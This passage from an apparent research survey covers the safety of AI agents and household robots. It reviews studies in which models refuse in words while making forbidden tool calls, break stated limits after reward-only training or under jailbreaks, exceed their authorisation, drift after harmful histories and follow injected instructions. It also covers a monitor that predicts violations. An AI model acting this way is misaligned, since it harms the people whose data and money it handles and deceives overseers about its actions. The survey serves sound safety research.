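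EMBGuard takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per check, which is fast enough to inspect a step before it begins, but a child can run more than a metre in that time. It cannot detect hazards outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove. It also does not work with vision-language-action models, because it takes actions as text input.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

Other safeguards work without interpreting the scene. An interlock makes one dangerous state impossible, such as a microwave running with its door open. Like a restricted permission in software, it works whatever the language model outputs. But it covers only the danger it was designed to prevent, so a door switch won't stop the microwave from running with a cat inside if the door is closed.

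A speed limit reduces both the chance of a collision and the harm it does. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its speed v cuts the energy to a quarter. The distance it needs to stop is

vt + v²/(2a)

where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration. With an illustrative reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 45 centimetres to stop. At half that speed it needs about 16. Force limits help once contact has happened, by stopping the motors from pushing harder than a set amount.

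A controller can also keep the robot inside a safe region. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, such as the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The controller limits the robot's approach speed to αh, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and up to 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres away. When the model outputs a faster movement, the controller substitutes the closest movement it allows.

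If the person stands still, h never falls below h₀e^(−αt), which is always above zero, so the robot never crosses the edge. This holds however badly the model plans, provided the sensors are accurate and the motors can carry out the correction. The distance must also be measured from the robot's nearest moving part, including a raised leg. A person who walks quickly towards the robot can still cross the edge.

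Cutting the power to a walking robot can make it fall on someone. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid meant to work safely near people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Kneeling presumably makes a fall less likely and less harmful, though a demonstration is not evidence about injuries. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety of this kind, while the use of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

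Speed limits and safe regions would not have kept the knife away from the child, since a robot can put a knife on the table slowly and without touching anyone. A guardrail that interprets the scene could detect the danger, but current ones are unreliable. A household robot therefore needs both kinds of protection, and together they will still miss some dangers.

### Injuries in 2025 and 2026

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to China Newsweek's *Five-year-old girl has four teeth kicked out, operator responds* (2026). Yangcheng Evening News's *Unitree robot kicks out girl's teeth, those involved respond* (2026) reports that staff were rehearsing a show and misjudged the safe distance. The museum also said the operator had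 made an error. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) instead attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior" and inadequate safety measures.

China Newsweek describes two similar cases. In February 2026 a humanoid in Chengdu left its preset path and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator. In June a humanoid performing martial arts in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. Nobody has established the cause of that kick, according to the AI Incident Database. None of the three shows had a barrier between the robot and the audience. A barrier would probably have prevented all three injuries, whatever software the robots were running.

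Laboratories have had accidents too. A Unitree robot that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Another thrashed while hanging from a crane and damaged equipment, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). In a third case, a robot thrashed in a similar way, which OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes to badly tuned balance software.

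None of these reports identifies a language model as the controller. They describe preset routines, copied movements, operator error and faulty balance control, so they are evidence about the danger of humanoids near people rather than about language models. They also do not show that language models control robots safely, because robots controlled by language models may still be rare in public places and news reports seldom specify the software.

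The measured failure rates come almost entirely from simulated or generated material. Zhang and colleagues used text descriptions, *SafeMind* used generated images and *EmbodiSafety* used frames from generated videos. EMBGuard's test photographs show real places, but its planning tests ran in a simulator. No physical robot carried out a plan in any of the four studies. As with the software benchmarks, their percentages are not estimates of how often harm occurs in real use.

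## Why does a model that refuses in conversation act unsafely with tools?

A model may decline when a user in a chat window asks for the medical details of everyone in a drug trial. If the same model has a database tool, it may run the query, sometimes while writing that it cannot help. The request and the weights are the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the context. Developers have tested refusal mostly in conversation, and good results on those tests may not reliably predict what the model does as an agent.

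### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this mismatch in six models that were among the strongest in February 2026. The models worked in six fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Most of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, a known trick for getting around refusals, such as asking the model to play an evil assistant. The analysis covers 17,420 runs, some of which used harmless requests as a control.

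A run's tool calls are safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. The run's text is safe if the final message refuses the request and reveals none of the personal data. A run counts toward the gap between the two if its text is safe but its tool calls are not.

For five of the six models, fewer than 10% of runs fell into the gap, but this is partly because the models often didn't refuse at all. A more useful figure is the share of text refusals that came with a forbidden call:

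runs with safe text and a forbidden call / runs with safe text

When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's text was safe in 266 runs, but the model attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. A system prompt with explicit safety instructions lowered the rates to between 1% and 31%, but there were still 219 runs in which the text was safe and the model attempted a forbidden call.

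Some of these runs are less alarming than they look, because the model may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on in its final message. That late refusal still protects the data to some extent, but it would not undo a deletion or a payment.

Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude called no tool at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira take this as a sign that Claude mostly avoided tools rather than choosing calls more safely. Their interpretation may be too harsh, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data was forbidden, so making no call was also the correct response.

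### The same bank transfer with and without a tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of the tool itself. They tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The bank's rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger sum to get around the limit.

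Each of the two models received 50 requests in each of five styles under three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the first condition, the model had no tools. In the second, it had a transfer tool that recorded violations but let them go through, and in the third, the tool blocked them. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a difference between conditions.

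One request was to move $2,000 as an "internal correction". Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With the permissive tool, it sent two $1,000 transfers. With the blocking tool, it tried to send the full $2,000.

| Style of request | Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules with tools | Mistral 7B broke the rules with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
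| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the reported rise from 0% to as much as 85% is partly built into the design. A fairer comparison is between what a model writes without tools and what it does with them. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, so its gap is large in most rows. Mistral broke the rules in 18% of its written answers to the arithmetic requests and 18% of those to the emergencies, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. In the emergencies, Mistral did no worse with tools than without.

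For the arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. They conclude that blocking hides about half of the unsafe behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that only one of the two tools let violations through. If 41 of the 50 runs with each tool attempted a violation, then 82 of 100 runs attempted one and 41 completed one.

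The experiment is good evidence that a model can state a rule correctly in conversation but break it when using a tool. The percentages come from one task in one simulated bank, and they don't carry over to other models, since even these two differed completely on the plain requests.

### Seeing the tools is often enough

The bank experiment changed two things at once, because the model could both see a tool and act freely. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested these changes separately in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in four stages. The first stage was an ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an agent but offered no tools. In the third, the model could see the tools but was told to answer in prose. In the fourth, it was told to act.

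| Model | Refused in chat | Refused when described as an agent | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference. Visible tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total fall in refusals across the eight models. That range dropped to 23% to 62% when the system prompt no longer asked for tool calls. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the chat replies and the runs with tools were scored differently. Another language model judged the chat replies, while a program looked for harmful calls in the runs with tools.

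### Does the format of a tool description weaken refusal?

Tool descriptions usually reach a model as a schema, which is a nested, machine-readable list of names, data types and required fields. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act unsafely with tools because of this format or because of what the descriptions mean.

They looked at the model's internal state. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction r, scaled to length 1. Any new request with activations x then gets the score

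x · r

A high score means the model's internal state resembles the one that harmful requests usually produce. Researchers often call r the refusal direction because shifting activations along it can make a model refuse.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one 93% of the time in chat, but only 74% of the time with the full agent context (chance would be 50%). Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised this to 89%, while replacing the words in the descriptions with nonsense but keeping the schema raised it only to 78%. The format therefore lowered the figure more than the content did, and two other small models showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with actions, until the format becomes a cue to act.

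Subtracting the schema's average effect from Llama's activations during generation raised refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 47.5% and reduced harmful calls from 95% to 45%. This shows that the format contributes to the unsafe calls. But doubling the correction's strength made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

In another test, which does not require access to activations, each model judged whether the request was safe before acting on it. The tool descriptions were either in their original format or in plain text.

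| Model | Refused harmful requests without a prior judgment | With a judgment, original format | With a judgment, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39% | 66% | 57% |

For Llama, the format made nearly all the difference. For the two proprietary models, most of the improvement came from simply asking for a judgment, and GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text. The format explanation is therefore strong for small open models and much weaker for these newer ones. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested models as judges of other agents' actions and similarly found that rewriting an action as a shell command barely changed the verdicts of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

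### The model still registers the harm

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools could still often tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but had a higher threshold for refusing. A direction learned from chats still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time when tools were present. At the same harm score, however, a model would typically refuse in chat and act with tools. This difference was largest for the requests that scored as least harmful.

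A model can also recognise in its written reasoning that a request is unsafe and still act on it. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four live passwords and keys.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a weakened refusal signal fully explains the problem by trying to restore the signal in five open models. With tools, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call. The refusal signal, measured as a score along the refusal direction, was lower with tools in four of the five models, and a low score predicted unsafe calls in all five.

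The researchers then set the score back to its level in chat. This prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in Gemma 3 27B, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all. The calls that models still made were unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to influence whether a model makes a call more than which call it makes. One weakness of the study is that the requests with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

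In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy studied how seven small open models decide whether to call a tool that only fetches a web page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Strengthening the refusal signal from chat cut harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by 12 points in Qwen2.5 7B. It had no measurable effect in the other three models. Refusing in words and not calling the tool are evidently connected, but how they are connected varies by model.

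### Did safety training cover the wrong outputs?

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly shaped the one that produces text. For example, in some of their runs GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its reply while passing the real values to a tool.

The two processes can't be fully separate, though, because safety instructions in the system prompt made tool calls safer in all six models. For GPT-5.2, they raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%.

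Nawal and colleagues tested more directly whether refusal training on text affects only text. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. The rate of harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and these models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. In the other four, the training also damaged ordinary tool use. This is pilot evidence, with one training run per model, but it shows that refusal training on conversations can carry over to tool use, though not dependably.

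Nobody has established when the gap first appears. Rodríguez and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their experiments whether it comes from pre-training, safety training, training in tool use or some combination of these.

### Pressure to complete the task

An agent might also break rules because the request makes the task seem urgent. The bank experiment gives this idea little support. Llama's violations fell from 63% to 12% when the request described an emergency, and to 44% when it claimed authority. The wording most effective at causing violations conveyed no urgency. It called the transfer an internal adjustment, which may have made the limit seem not to apply. Gupta and colleagues found that high-pressure wording raised the share of refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 52% to 66% in Qwen3 14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral 7B, but not in their other three models.

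Direct instructions to use tools have a more consistent effect. Telling the model to act lowered refusals further in all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested. A system prompt that encouraged tool use also led to more forbidden calls in five of the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. The exception, DeepSeek V3.2, made fewer calls of any kind. Developers have good reason to write such instructions, since an agent that never uses its tools is useless. The pressure that matters most may therefore come from the developer rather than the user.

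### Rewards that count only success

Most of the evidence so far concerns requests that a model should refuse. An agent can also break a stated limit during a harmless task, and training may directly reward it for doing so.

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for completing tasks as well as for outputs that people prefer. A common method samples several attempts at one task and compares each reward Rᵢ with the group's average:

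Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage, A, more likely. Suppose the task is to free disk space and the reward depends only on the space freed. Deleting old downloads and deleting a colleague's records earn the same reward if they free the same space, so training favours neither. If deleting the records frees more space, training favours deleting them.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with exactly this conflict. The agent can finish each task within the rules, but

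highest reward within the rules < highest reward for breaking them

In one task, an agent may make only a limited number of calls to an outside service, but extra calls get more work done. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and rewarded only its performance on the task. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained this conflict, yet after 128 updates the model broke the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts, even though the instructions stated the limit throughout. In a software repair task, the reported score rose while the repairs got worse.

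Shen also trained models with a fixed penalty λ for any violation. Following the rules becomes the best strategy once λ is larger than the extra reward for breaking them. If the best permitted attempt earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 1.0 (illustrative figures), λ must exceed 0.3. On 32 new tasks whose rules changed during the task, the penalty raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, with no loss of useful work.

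In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found a similar effect on command-line tasks. A penalty reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per task. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. But the model failed about 90% of its tasks either way, so we can't tell from this result how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. In a separate test, a penalty with no reward for success taught the model to do nothing.

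Both studies show that such rewards can cause violations in small models. They don't show that this happened in commercial models, although Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 needed more training on impossible tasks suggests that it may have. These rewards are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it also appears in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which came out before this kind of training became common.

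### What is known about newer models

The data on proprietary models are already dated. Pan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, working as agents, refused only about 40% of harmful requests. In Nawal and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and for 93% to 99% of harmless ones. These models were clearly less willing to act on harmful requests, but they did not reliably refuse them.

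None of these studies covers the models that cheated least in Gray Swan's December results. The closest recent evidence is the *AGENTBOUNDARY* benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never acted without permission. That is far better than the February results, but the benchmark included no jailbreaks and did not compare tool use with conversation. A matched comparison on the newest models would not need a large budget, since Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on model access for their entire experiment.

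## Why does an agent's behaviour change in the course of a task?

An agent's behaviour can change during a task because its context grows, even though its weights stay the same. New content in the context can make an unsafe action more likely. On the office server, the agent's false claim about exports_old had this effect.

### Past actions as precedent

In *History Anchors* (2026), Rodríguez Salgado tested whether a record of harmful actions leads a model to choose another. Each of the 100 scenarios lists three harmful things the agent has already done and offers four next steps, two safe and two harmful. In one scenario, the agent has looked for, bought and studied a leaked exam paper. It can now tell the instructor, ask for an official ruling, keep using the paper or share the answers.

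Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step under neutral instructions, but they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios when an added sentence told them to stay consistent with the strategy in their history. The added sentence had little effect when all three past actions were safe, and none of the 17 tested models then chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time. With the sentence in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose a harmful step after one harmful past action, while GPT-5.5 did so 3% of the time or less after one and 76% of the time after two.

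Smaller models from the same companies were less affected (14% for Claude Haiku 4.5). Rodríguez Salgado suggests that this is because stronger models are better at continuing a pattern. They may instead be better at following the added instruction, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It shows that, for these four models, a harmful history can give an innocent-looking instruction a harmful meaning, but it does not show that the history is enough without the instruction.

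The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a second run with three harmful past actions and the same sentence, Opus 4.7 chose harmful steps about 70% rather than 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 5% rather than 22% of the time. The models ran with reasoning turned off and only picked an option from a list.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier actions in a task can influence an agent even when nobody asks it to be consistent. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from other people pressed them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, usually identified the right goal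 but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

Ordinary errors can spread in the same way. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes earlier experiments with simple lookups and sums, in which mistakes in a model's history caused more mistakes, whatever the model's size. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Reasoning does not reliably stop a model from following harmful precedent, though. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned throughout its attack on PyPI, and a reminder of the rules still lost much of its effect after three more turns of the model's own activity.

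### Going beyond what the user authorised

An agent can also widen its task without any bad example to follow. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe an agent's permission as a boundary

B = (D, T, S, H)

where D is the data it may read, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may continue. Authorisation drift occurs when at least one action falls outside B and nobody instructed the agent to go there. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

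The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised one. Details in the tool results make the next unauthorised step look natural but contain no instructions. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authorisation | Completed the task within its authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
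| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

More capable models generally drifted more. Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted, but it completed few tasks. Ministral 3 14B, which is far from the strongest model, finished the most tasks within bounds. Most of the drift was avoidable, since 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded and stayed within bounds.

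Agents tended to collect unnecessary data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and to expand the task or continue for too long between 60% and 80%. This timing may partly reflect where the tasks' designers placed the temptations.

Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs went out of bounds, and they do not present these rates as estimates for ordinary work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of the trial runs, which may be one reason it has the highest rate in the table. A human reviewer checked 20 tasks and found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them.

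### Preferences from other parts of life

Many agents store notes about their user and add them to the context of later tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested whether personal preferences in these notes affect professional work to which they are irrelevant. For example, an agent that remembers its user likes to skim novels may set validation to "quick" rather than "comprehensive" when it later merges a large product catalogue.

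Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios. In each one, the researchers count how many important settings change for the worse compared with a run without memories. They do this once with neutral memories and once with memories that express a preference, such as impatience or thrift. The effect of the preference is

Δ = r_b − r_n

where r_b and r_n are the shares of important settings that got worse with the biased and the neutral memories. Across eight models, r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and r_n from 0.05 to 0.12.

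These are worst cases, because a language model wrote each scenario and revised it over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some memories also shared words, such as "quick", with the tool's settings. Swapping memories between scenarios to remove this overlap preserved 85% of the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains part of the result, and more of it for some models than for others.

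Real tools have similar settings. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 tools as vulnerable. Dabas and colleagues used memories designed to make GPT-5.2 choose worse settings, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. At these rates, about 14% of all the tools scanned would be vulnerable to such memories. In one case, the model made a private repository of health-related code public.

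Activations inside Llama 3.3 70B suggest why this happens. Memories of a user's thrift, for instance, shifted them in the same direction as an explicit instruction to save money. Common memory software can add to the problem by storing a preference as a general rule, without the context that shows where it applies.

### Repeating actions

An agent may also repeat an action because it misreads the result. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) call this operational hallucination, in which the agent's actions fit its reasoning but not the actual state of the task. In one run, an agent correctly calculated an average profit from a file, then kept rereading the file and recalculating the figure until it reached the ten-turn limit.

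The researchers counted a run as stuck if it contained at least three identical tool calls in a row. Four of their seven models got stuck at least once when they acted without first reflecting on the request, but only Llama 3.1 did so on the harmless task. The study used four tasks and mostly older models, with one run for each combination, so it shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

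Larger tests suggest that such repetition is common in some models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used the same definition and found it in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call at some point in 30% to 45% of tasks. The share rose to 66.9% when its search tool returned only one result per query.

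An empty result is easy to misread because it can mean either that a file does not exist or that the tool has stopped working. In an example from *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a search tool stopped working partway through a task. Qwen3.6 27B kept suggesting new reasons why the file might have a different name, and called the broken tool again each time.

### Rules lost in a summary

A long task can produce more text than a model can accept. Many agent programs then use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for which most summaries failed during training, and a fallback kept only a fragment of the history. The agent repeated finished work, and its average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

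Compaction can also delete a safety rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. The models never broke a rule while it was visible, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. The rate was zero when the rule survived in the summary and 38% when it didn't, which implies that the summaries lost the rule about four times out of five. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined records of real users' sessions and found that summaries drop limits such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent that breaks a rule lost this way does so unknowingly, because the rule is no longer in its context.

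### Instructions in retrieved material

The longer an agent works, the more text it reads that other people wrote, and some of this text may contain a prompt injection. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can't just ignore every instruction in the text, because some are legitimate. For example, a website may ask the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

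*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted injections in files, file names, terminal output and similar material across 40 computing tasks. The injections' average success rate across 19 models was 19.6% according to a model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and explicit refusals were rare for every model.

Models that took more steps in normal runs tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of about 0.5). But for any given model, task length did not correlate with attack success, so this benchmark gives little reason to think that working for longer makes the same model easier to hijack. The position of the injection may matter more. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found, in a small test of two older models, that cleaning only the first tool result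 would have covered 67% of the successful attacks.

Injections can also succeed against newer models. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 91% against agents that controlled robot arms and ran on GPT-6-generation models. These percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so each may rest on as few as 11 cases.

### Do agents become safer or less safe over a session?

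Most of the effects described so far suggest that agents get worse as their context grows. But Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents acted more safely later in a session. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. The table shows how often the models acted safely.

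| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 earlier task | 5 earlier tasks | 20 earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

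The models' scores on ordinary tool-use tests barely changed, so the models did not become safer by losing the ability to act. Safety usually still improved when the researchers replaced the agent's replies with unrelated text, so the users' earlier requests seem to matter more than the replies. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate a more cautious "agent persona", but they did not test this directly. Safety rose by an average of 23 percentage points on a benchmark with explicitly harmful requests, but by only 8 on a second benchmark with less obvious harms.

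*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues that models use early text less reliably as the context grows. A robot's safety rule may appear once, at the start of a conversation that then runs for hundreds of steps, so the robot may follow the rule less reliably later in the task.

Both accounts can be right because they concern different dangers. In the cold-start experiment, the model has to recognise a harmful request in the newest text in its context, while in the robot example it has to keep applying a safety rule that is among the oldest. The same agent could get better at refusing new harmful requests during a task while getting worse at following old rules. The content of the history also matters, since the cold-start sessions contained ordinary work and the *History Anchors* scenarios contained misconduct.

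Context length by itself has no consistent effect on refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. It fell to 10% according to the paper's summary, but only to half its original level according to the results section. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution, because it also completed far fewer harmless tasks.

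### Modelling drift as a Markov chain

The formula for failure over many steps gives every step the same risk. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) lets the risk depend on what the agent has already done. It classifies each point in a run by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these three factors into one of five risk levels. For example, reading passwords puts the agent at "elevated" or higher, and irreversibly sending sensitive data over a network counts as a violation.

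They then treat the run as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The table gives the probability of moving in one step from the level on the left to the level at the top. They estimated these probabilities from 285 runs by Claude Sonnet.

| | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
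| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent at the safe level can reach a violation in two steps by passing through the mild or the elevated level. The probability is

0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07 ≈ 0.05

Repeating the calculation gives a probability of about 27% that a violation occurs within five steps. If the table is treated as a matrix and raised to the power h, the entry in its last column is the probability of a violation within h steps.

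The model also implies that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs forever, because it assumes that the level never falls and that a violation can be reached from every level. Real runs end, and those in the study averaged 8.3 steps.

The important assumption is that the current level contains everything relevant about the past. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this by predicting the next level from the current one alone, and were right 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6% when they added the previous level, and to 83.6% when they also added the one before that. A statistical test also rejected the assumption. This is to be expected because the model's next output depends on its whole context. Reducing that context to one of five levels discards nearly all of it, so two agents at the same level may have very different histories.

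The levels also don't account for the type of task. An agent at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. The risk is higher at the mild level because the table combines four types of task, and mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks. All 100 of those ended in a violation, compared with only 3% of coding runs and 4% of system administration runs.

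The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain to each type of task and built a monitor that warns of likely violations. In 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. But the type of task may account for nearly all of this success. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), without observing the agent. The monitor's advantage is that it warns during the run, on average 3.7 steps before the violation.

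Some of the violation labels may also be wrong. They depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email can be labelled as leaking the data even if it removed that data before sending. Some of the communication agents may have been labelled unsafe only for sending the email their user had asked for.

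## Can a small change to a model's weights make it unsafe?

A change to an agent's weights can also make it less safe, even if its context stays the same. Most small changes have no visible effect on safety, but a few have a large one, and the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect.

Parameter-level instability means that a small change to the weights, or one made for another purpose, causes a large change in safety-relevant behaviour. The change to the weights might come from further training, quantization or a memory fault.

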